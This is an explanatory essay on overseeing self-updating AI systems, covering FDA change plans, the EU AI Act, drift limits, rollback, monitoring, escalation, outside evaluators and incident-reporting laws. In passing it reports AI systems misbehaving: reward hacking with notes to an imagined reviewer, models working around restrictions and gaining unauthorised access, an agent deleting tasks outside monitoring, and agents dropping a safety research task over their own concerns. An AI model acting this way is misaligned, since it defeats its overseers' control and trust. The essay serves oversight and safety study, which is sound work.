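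The *modification protocol* covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it, install the update and monitor it after release. It sets the pass mark in advance. Suppose the original software detects 92% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. To pass, a retrained version has to raise significantly fewer false alarms, and the test has to show with statistical confidence that the new version still detects at least 90% of emergencies. If it fails, the manufacturer records the failure and keeps the old version.

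The *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Assessing the changes together is sensible because the adjustments that made GPT-4o sycophantic had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately.

A plan covers only what it describes. In FDA's example, the retrained alarm software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application before it can offer the software for that purpose, however well the prediction works. In another example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different standard for judging correct answers, so it also needs a new application because it did not follow its own protocol.

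FDA examines the plan, but the manufacturer examines each update and keeps the results in its own records. When an update fails a test, the manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when the test equipment broke, but a company in a hurry will be tempted to find such causes. The main deterrent is that FDA can seek seizure of the product or an injunction if a manufacturer departs from its plan.

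Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers had no predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The most developed design for approving updates in advance therefore has a short record, and the guidance gives only hypothetical examples of it.

### Change control and language models

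The FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a language model to talk with patients, UpDoc, which helps people with type 2 diabetes manage their medication. According to McGuireWoods, a law firm, UpDoc received clearance in December 2025, and its maker describes it as the first of its kind. MedTech Dive, however, reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The discrepancy may depend on whether UpDoc's pilots at a few hospital systems count as being on the market. Clearance of a device that contains a language model does not mean that the model may retrain itself.

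FDA's guidance on change control plans is open to automatic updates, including continuous ones, but treats them as an evolving area and suggests clear limits on what they may change. FDA is still working out its approach to language models. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for public comments on testing before release and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the paper poses 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments in response.

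FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices includes the idea of accepting less evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, the monitoring could include repeating the original tests against the original pass marks, having independent clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for drift. A manufacturer would test a modified device on the same capabilities as before, possibly under a change control plan. FDA also asks what should happen when another company supplies the language model and updates it, which could change the device without its manufacturer having planned it.

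A change control plan works best for software with one job and a clear measure of success. The alarm software is judged mainly on detection and false alarms. A general assistant has thousands of jobs, and retraining its weights can affect any of them. The support assistant's operator could plausibly plan to "add notes about new products, provided that answers about refunds do not change". A plan to "learn from customers' feedback" would describe the method but not the resulting changes.

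### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also lets a provider plan changes in advance. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. An ordinary customer support assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. For example, a recruitment tool might favour graduates of one university, then learn from the records of the people hired on its advice. The article requires measures against such feedback loops but does not prescribe a test for them.

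Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before release, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn after release, however, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

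This resembles an FDA plan, but for most uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself, so no outside body has to agree that the planned range is narrow enough. The Act requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, but it sets no general limit on how far a score may fall and does not explicitly require a comparison with the original version.

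As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The later dates apply only if that amendment is in force, so a provider should check the Act's current text before planning.

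### Limits on drift

In an essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes four proposals for models whose weights change during use. The first is a drift bound, which limits how far a model can move from the state that evaluators tested before it needs a new evaluation. The others are detailed logs of what the model has learned, a separation between stable parts and parts that learn, and continuous certification, in which regulators can see the model's behaviour in real time. The Initiative acknowledges that none of these is fully developed.

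Deciding what a drift bound should measure is hard. The distance between two sets of weights is easy to calculate, but a small change to some weights can matter more than a large change to others. Small changes to the other components can also matter a lot. Shao and colleagues found that a harmless-looking change to a workflow removed most of its refusals.

Measuring behaviour would be more useful, for example by tracking the share of test requests that the system now answers differently. But many of those differences will be improvements, so a limit strict enough to catch harm will also trigger evaluations for harmless changes. An average can also hide harm to a small group. If a chatbot began to give bad advice to 2% of its users and treated everyone else as before, its overall score would fall by at most two points. The operator would therefore need separate limits for different topics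 and types of user.

The Oxford essay also suggests monitoring the model's internal features. If researchers could identify, say, 50 features that make a model refuse harmful requests, software could check after every batch of updates that they still worked. This might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a model at one moment, and researchers lack mature ways to follow such features through training.

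### Keeping safety parts fixed

Separating the fixed parts from the learning parts is difficult inside a neural network, where the same weights can serve both safety and ability. It is easier in the software around the model. IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM medical device* describes such a division in UpDoc. The conversational part collects blood glucose readings and other information from the patient, while a physician defines the instructions for insulin doses, so the language model can't create a new dosing rule. It could still record a reading incorrectly, and a sound rule might then produce the wrong dose.

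Shao and colleagues' coding agent became less cautious through its stored strategies alone, without any change to its weights, so freezing the component that had the safety training is not enough. A fixed component protects users only if it has final control over the system's actions. For example, the support assistant might learn anything about refunds, while a separate payment program blocks payments over $50 unless a manager approves them. This works because someone can state the rule exactly, but nobody can write a comparable rule against flattery or subtly bad advice.

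Fixed rules also become outdated. If the company raises its refund limit to $80, someone has to change the payment program, and a human signs off on that change.

### Sign-off for goals and safety rules

If people must approve only changes to goals or safety rules, they have few decisions to make, and each can come with an explanation and test results. The evidence on reviewers favours this over having them approve every action. This approach should catch an agent that proposes to delete a line from its own instructions, such as a ban on sharing customer data.

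Requiring approval for rule changes is much weaker against changes that nobody labels as rule changes. The simulated agent that began handing out refunds never proposed a new refund policy. When an agent in SEABench stopped a tool from removing private details by default, it changed a safety rule in practice, but an operator might classify that edit as a tool change and never send it for review. The operator therefore needs a way to recognise such edits, which again raises the problem of testing each change by its effects.

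### Shao and colleagues' checklist

Shao and colleagues combine several of these designs in a deployment checklist with 11 items, grouped here under their four headings:

- code: run it in an isolated environment, and scan new or modified tools for security faults
- self-modification: keep a permanent log with labelled safe versions, have a tested way to roll back, and run safety tests on each changed component before use
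- behaviour: watch for unusual actions, have software continually try to provoke failures, and require human review of any attempt to change basic goals or safety limits
- governance: require human approval for high-stakes actions, prepare a plan for incidents, and keep only essential data, with personal details removed automatically

Their experiments did not test any of these items as written. They also propose checking a tool when the agent creates it and again when the agent reuses it in a new setting, but say they did not test this.

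Other researchers have tested designs similar to some of these. Mao and colleagues' two checks on saved skills are the best evidence for testing a component before use. SEABench's monitor of agents' reasoning caught most harmful answers but raised many false alarms. Human approval of actions worked poorly in Anthropic's test of Claude Code, where people approved actions carelessly. The checklist gives file writes as an example of a high-stakes action, but coding agents write files constantly, so an operator who required approval for every write would encourage the same carelessness.

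The remaining items are mostly ordinary good software practice, and it would be unreasonable to wait for an experiment before keeping a log. But the checklist is a better reason to adopt these safeguards than to believe that a system with all 11 is safe. Shao and colleagues themselves call the strategies necessary but insufficient.

### The problem of small steps

Suppose the support assistant handles 95% of safety tests correctly. Its gate rejects any update that scores more than half a point below the previous version. If every update loses exactly half a point, none fails the test, and after 20 updates the score is

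95 − 20 × 0.5 = 85

The assistant now fails three times as many safety tests as it did at the start. On a five-hour schedule, this would take just over four days.

A fixed baseline prevents this. If the gate also rejects any version more than one point below the original, it will stop the third update, at 93.5%. Comparing each update with the previous version is still useful because it catches a sudden loss and shows which update caused it. The FDA recommends both comparisons for devices with a change control plan.

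Large differences are also much easier to measure than small ones. A fall from 95% to 85% is usually detectable with 200 test requests per version. An operator needs about 30,000 requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point loss from a score near 95%, assuming the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and different requests for each version. A gate with 1,000 requests would usually miss a half-point loss, even if its rules forbade one.

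A fixed baseline eventually has to change because products gain new functions. An assistant that can issue refunds, for example, needs safety tests that its predecessor did not. But each new baseline permits a further loss. If the operator reset the baseline every month, a permitted loss of one point could add up to 12 points in a year. A reset should therefore require a full evaluation and a human decision. FDA has a similar rule for many devices. A manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one must use the older device as it was before any changes under its plan. The updated version can serve as a comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a new application.

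A single overall score can also hide a loss. If the safety test weights ten topics equally, a ten-point fall on one topic lowers the overall score by only one point, and small gains on the others can cancel it out. The baseline should therefore include a separate score for each important topic.

### Why one test set wears out

A self-updating system can learn the test if test conversations enter its memory or training data. The operator can prevent this by testing a copy of the system and then deleting the copy. It is harder to prevent developers from gradually fitting the system to the test questions, which can happen even if they never train on them, because they see which versions pass and keep the methods that produced those versions.

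Chance is enough to cause trouble. Suppose that a version has to score 95% on 1,000 requests, and that its true score is 94%. It has about a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck. If developers try 20 such versions and their results vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The developers might honestly believe they have found an improvement. A second test with new requests would catch most of the versions that passed by chance, since only one in ten of them would pass again.

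The FDA advises manufacturers to keep test data away from anyone developing the software. It asks those who plan to reuse the data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. This is harder to prevent for a system that updates every five hours, because testing each update means about 33 tests a week, which can reveal a great deal about even hidden questions.

Scores on different tests are not comparable, so an operator who wants both fresh questions and a fixed baseline can keep the original system and run both versions on the same new requests, as with replayed conversations. This roughly doubles the amount of testing. The operator must also save everything that shaped the original's behaviour, including its memory, tools and instructions as well as its weights.

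### What rollback can restore

Every gate will let some harmful updates through, so the operator also needs a way to undo them. Weights can be restored exactly, and the main difficulty is choosing which checkpoint to restore. If a fault began somewhere among 144 checkpoints, testing the middle one and then repeatedly halving the range would find the first faulty checkpoint in at most eight rounds. This works only if the test reliably detects the fault and the fault persisted after it appeared. The operator also has to remove the feedback that caused the fault, or the restored model may learn it again.

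*Memory* is easy to restore from a saved copy, but doing so may erase information that users have added since and still need. If the support assistant's memory is restored to last Monday's version, it will lose the record that a customer moved house on Tuesday. Deleting only the harmful notes avoids this, provided the operator can find them all, along with every summary or tool that the assistant based on them. The logs that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes would help if they recorded the source of each change. Rolling back one agent's memory does not affect any copies that other agents have made.

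A rollback can't undo actions the system has already taken. Returning GPT-5.6 Sol to an earlier version would not bring back the three virtual machines it wrongly cleaned up. A company can ask for mistaken refunds back and restore deleted files if it has copies, but it can't make someone forget a leaked medical record. It can at least find out whom the fault affected. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and tell patients about any difference that matters to their care. The support assistant's operator could do the same with conversations from the faulty period, if its records show which version produced each answer.

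How long an operator should hold an update before releasing it depends partly on what the system can do. The operator can reasonably release a change quickly if the assistant only drafts replies for staff to send. If the assistant can pay out money or delete accounts, the same change needs stricter testing before release, or a fixed limit on those actions while the operator monitors the new version.

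## Designs for review, escalation and outside scrutiny

Once a harmful update has passed a gate, the damage it does depends on how soon a warning reaches someone who can stop the system. Separate arrangements, most of them new in 2026, determine whether anyone outside the company learns of the failure.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the support assistant tells a man where another customer's parcel will arrive because he claims to be her brother. The monitor flags the conversation at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday.

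Detection only puts the alert in a queue with about 1,000 others that day. Unless staff sort the queue by possible harm, the alert could wait for hours. Someone with a separate budget should decide how suspicious a conversation must look before the monitor flags it, because a manager who pays for the reviewers could cut costs by making the monitor less sensitive.

The *first review* comes at 1 p.m. The transcript looks like an isolated mistake, and closing the alert takes one click. To judge it properly, the reviewer needs to see the customer's account, the version of the assistant that replied and the stored notes it had read. He also needs permission to keep a case open before he can explain it. A target for alerts closed per hour would discourage that. Anthropic has had trouble at this step. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors flagged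 some faulty exercises used to train its models, but reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the exercises stayed in use too long.

The reviewer searches for similar conversations and finds 14 since Thursday. Colleagues had already closed two of them as isolated mistakes. His *severity rating* should reflect the worst plausible harm, the number of people affected and whether the failure is still happening. A leaked address could endanger a customer who is hiding from a relative, and the leaks are continuing, so he rates the failure as serious. Nobody responsible for the product's sales should set this rating, because a high one can mean lost business and a report to a regulator.

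Escalation can take much longer than detection. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, quotes OpenAI's timings for one incident. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent's run went on for another 2.5 hours. The reviewer may have needed some of that time to understand the behaviour, but a reviewer with the power to pause a run can pause it first and investigate afterwards.

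For a *pause or rollback*, the incident lead can block the assistant from looking up orders, stop it from saving new notes, restore last Wednesday's memory or take the whole assistant offline. At 2:30 she saves a copy for the engineers, then blocks order look-ups and new notes. If the assistant kept learning during the investigation, it could copy the mistake into other notes. She needs authority to do this without asking the head of the product, who will hear complaints about the pause but might never hear about the leaks. A mistaken pause means only a few hours of poorer service, so it is sensible to let one person order a pause but require a second person's approval to end it. The pause comes five and a half hours after the alert, which spent four of those hours in the queue.

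Anthropic made a larger rollback in February 2026, when it undid three days of training on the model Mythos Preview. Staff had seen signs of reward hacking, including notes the model wrote to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They resumed training from an earlier checkpoint and changed the exercises so that the model would not learn the habit again. The decision was probably easier than it would be for a live product, because no customers would lose service.

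During *diagnosis*, the engineers find a note that the assistant saved on Thursday after a well-rated conversation. That customer had permission to collect her brother's parcel, but the assistant wrote that relatives may be given delivery details. The engineers delete the note from a copy of the assistant and replay all 15 conversations, and the leaks stop. The team that built the memory knows best how to do this work, but it also has a reason to blame one bad note rather than its own rules for writing notes, so someone from another team should check the explanation.

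To *repair* the system, the engineers remove the note and any summaries based on it, and add an identity check that the assistant can't change. The company also has to tell the 15 customers, which may require a senior manager to overrule colleagues who worry about publicity.

Finally, staff write a new test with 200 conversations in which people claim to be relatives, colleagues or lawyers. Repeating the original 15 conversations would mostly show that the assistant can now handle those specific cases, such as the ones involving brothers and parcels. The person in charge of the test needs the power to block any update that fails it, even a popular one.

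### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI went through a similar sequence in 2026 with an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. While employees were using it on a limited scale, under monitoring, the model worked around restrictions and took actions it had no permission to take. OpenAI suggests that its existing tests may have missed this because they were meant for models that work on shorter tasks.

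After pausing access, the company wrote tests based on the incidents and trained the model further, partly because the model had become worse at remembering instructions during long runs. The company also built a monitor that reads the whole run, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

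The replay is weak evidence about new failures because every situation in it came from an old failure. OpenAI also warns that the model would not necessarily attempt the same action twice, so a replay without incident may only mean that the model never attempted the action. By the rule of three, 30 replays without a serious miss would still be consistent with a serious miss in one run out of ten. The later weeks of monitored use are stronger evidence, although that evidence depends on how well the monitor works.

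The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the alarm was false. This is quick, and the user knows what the task was for. But the user also wants the task finished, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved an obviously dangerous command. It would be safer to send a record of every pause to someone else as well.

OpenAI did not describe the model as self-updating. If the model had been self-updating, the replay would have supported restoring only the version OpenAI tested, and staff would have had to repeat the replay as the model changed.

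Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview also supports starting with limited use. The company introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after this review. The review was too short to include the long tasks that worried the company most.

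### Stopping an action or reviewing it later

In the invented case, the man had the address before anyone read the alert. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes automated monitoring of agents while they work, so that software can halt an action or pass it to a person. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups. It would match the strength of the monitoring to three things:

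- stakes: summarising a document needs less monitoring than handling financial data or affecting someone's health
- reversibility: a transfer of money, a deleted record or a sent message needs more than work in an isolated test environment
- affordances, or what the agent is able to do: an agent that picks its own tools or keeps memory between sessions needs more than one with fixed tools and a fixed workflow

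An agent may need closer monitoring when its operator turns on memory, even if its job stays the same. A self-updating system can also change how much monitoring it needs. For example, if an assistant that only drafts replies writes itself a tool for issuing refunds, its actions become harder to reverse and its operator should reassess it.

Limiting real-time checks to the riskiest actions makes false alarms tolerable. If the support assistant's monitor halted every conversation it flagged, it would interrupt about 1,000 innocent customers a day. Suppose that 10,000 of the million daily conversations involve paying out money or revealing personal details. If the monitor halts only the flagged conversations in that group, it interrupts about ten innocent customers a day, and reviewers can read the other alerts later.

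Reviewers can't prevent harm they find after the event, but they can use evidence that wasn't yet available to a real-time monitor. A monitor that checked one conversation at a time might not have flagged the brother's story, while a reviewer could see 15 similar leaks and connect them to one note. Later review is also better suited to catching gradual changes, in which no single action is alarming.

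Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, and that a poorly tuned monitor can overwhelm people or miss critical failures. It calls for more research on how to design and evaluate monitors. Its proposal is more useful for deciding where to put a monitor than for predicting how much the monitor will catch.

Anthropic moved towards real-time detection after three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during security tests. The company had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it usually ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic began the investigation that found the three incidents. It has since built a classifier for its internal security tests that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the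 task and alerts a person.

### Traffic that nobody monitored

A company can have a good monitor and fail to run it on part of its traffic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discloses that from May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk with Claude and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

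A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious conversations. Reviewers received no alerts from these platforms, but they would also have received none if the classifiers had been working and nobody had misused the models.

Anthropic could still audit the period because it had kept the raw transcripts. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from authorised attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the authorised attempts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

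This is reassuring, but staff read only 92 transcripts from the whole period. The conclusion depends on Sonnet's ability to recognise a dangerous conversation, which Anthropic could check with planted examples. The company concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist, and revised its February rating of the risk from very low to low.

An audit is much harder without records. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, describes an agent that deleted many tasks while running outside the monitoring system. Staff could not establish its intent because the logs that might have explained its behaviour did not exist. The commentary recommends separate controls for logging and blocking, and regular tests of whether each monitor raises an alert when a known violation is sent through it.

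The operator of a self-updating system would have to repeat that check as the system changes. A new tool may send data by an unmonitored route, and a new memory store may hold unlogged notes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing Claude itself could not have revealed Anthropic's disabled classifiers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more generally that many risks depend on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to warnings. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, wants outside evaluators to work within AI companies with access equivalent to an employee's, and has been preparing to do this work itself.

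In October 2026 Anthropic began giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help attackers or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

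In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets the terms. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

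Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, readers could not tell whether assessors found no problems because there were none or because they had seen very little.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of the promise. A short visit would be a particular problem for a self-updating system. On Cursor's five-hour schedule, six weeks would cover about 200 checkpoints, and the updates would continue after the assessors left.

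Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) criticizes Anthropic's arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objecting that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is hard to answer, because METR can publish a warning but can't, as a regulator with legal powers might, order Anthropic to stop using a model.

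### METR's findings

METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's August report under more restrictive terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

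The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

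This kind of reassurance would be weaker for a self-updating system, which may acquire new abilities after release. Jurkovic and colleagues assessed fixed models and did not address this case.

METR had much better access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

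Readers then have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers this a poor basis for safety standards because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can check a company's figures against agreed rules, but an AI evaluator often has to decide what to measure. Cotra still sees a useful role for outside evaluators, but her argument suggests they should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible so other researchers can challenge their conclusions.

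### Internal and independent teams

An internal team usually has the best access because it can read private logs, rerun a conversation and question the engineer who wrote the code. In the Anthropic cases, the company decided how much outsiders could see. Even full access doesn't guarantee that a team will look in the right place, since Anthropic's staff overlooked the contractor platforms for eleven months.

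Internal teams are also much faster than outside reviewers. METR published its first review of the August report on October 20, more than three months after the report's July 15 cutoff for the company's models. That delay would be far too long for a system that updates every few hours. In an emergency, outsiders are useful mainly when they notice something first. The Next Web reports that an outside tip alerted Anthropic to contractors who had gained unauthorised access to its models. The access had been open for several weeks, but the company contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it.

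The main argument for independent teams is that they can be more candid than a company's own staff. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI apparently knew about one incident for months before it became public. An employee who wants to disclose such an incident may have to persuade reluctant managers. METR has published conclusions less favourable than Anthropic's own. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Later, in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

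Internal reviewers can also be candid. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check part of the August report for omissions. The review took 24 minutes and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", a criticism Anthropic published. However, a model trained by Anthropic is not an independent judge of the company, and Anthropic chose to publish without fully addressing the criticisms.

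It therefore makes sense for an internal team to detect and stop failures, and for an outside team to check its work. The outside team could read a random sample of the alerts that reviewers dismissed, and compare a list of all the company's traffic with the traffic the monitors cover. Neither check requires the outside team to respond within hours.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are largely voluntary. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose legal duties, but on different groups of companies.

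Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Green would probably consider this last requirement optimistic. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities.

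California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, which the laws define by the amount of computing used in training. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, normally every three months, to send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to SB 53.

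| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | For listed uses, 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2027 if the postponement is in force |
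| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of similar models, with the main duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Similar critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

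SB 53 also uses the $500 million threshold to decide which developers must publish a plan. The critical safety incidents it defines include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The leak of 15 addresses would probably not trigger any of these reporting duties, because the support assistant is probably not high-risk under the EU Act and the company that runs it probably rents its model from a frontier developer. Privacy law might still require a report.

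Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A self-updating system may make such a change without anyone deciding to do so. The provider should therefore save a complete copy of the system and freeze updates as soon as it suspects a serious incident.

### Drift without an incident

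Suppose a recruitment tool learns from employers' decisions. At first it recommends 20% of the men and 20% of the women who apply. The rate for women then falls by a quarter of a percentage point each month, reaching 14% after two years. No single rejection would look like an incident, and nobody could identify the day the tool began to fail.

The EU Act comes closest to covering this case. Recruitment is a high-risk use, and Article 72 requires the provider to follow the tool's performance over time. If the change breaches discrimination law, it may also count as a serious incident under Article 73, even without a sudden event. But the 15-day reporting limit runs from when someone becomes aware of the incident. A provider that tracks only overall accuracy may never compare the figures for men and women, and so never discover that it has something to report. That provider might be breaking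 its duty to monitor, but a regulator would have to examine its monitoring plan to find out.

The American laws are less likely to apply. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A gradual increase in bad advice could harm many people without meeting this definition. SB 53 also requires developers to publish information about a substantially modified model before they release it, but a series of small updates might never include one that counts as substantial.

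Anthropic has described a small case of drift spreading through shared memory. Several Claude agents working on a safety research task shared a notebook. One wrote that it would stop looking for new techniques because of concerns about the task, and others followed. Their automated scores still looked normal. Three days later someone noticed slow progress and opened the notebook. Nobody was hurt and the agents had recorded the decision openly, so none of the three reporting duties would have applied.

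An operator can cover such cases with an internal rule that treats crossing a drift limit as an incident. For example, if the recruitment tool's recommendation rate for women fell more than two points below its original level, the monitoring software would open a case and assign it to a named person. If the rate fell by a quarter of a point a month, the case would open in the ninth month, even if no applicant had complained.
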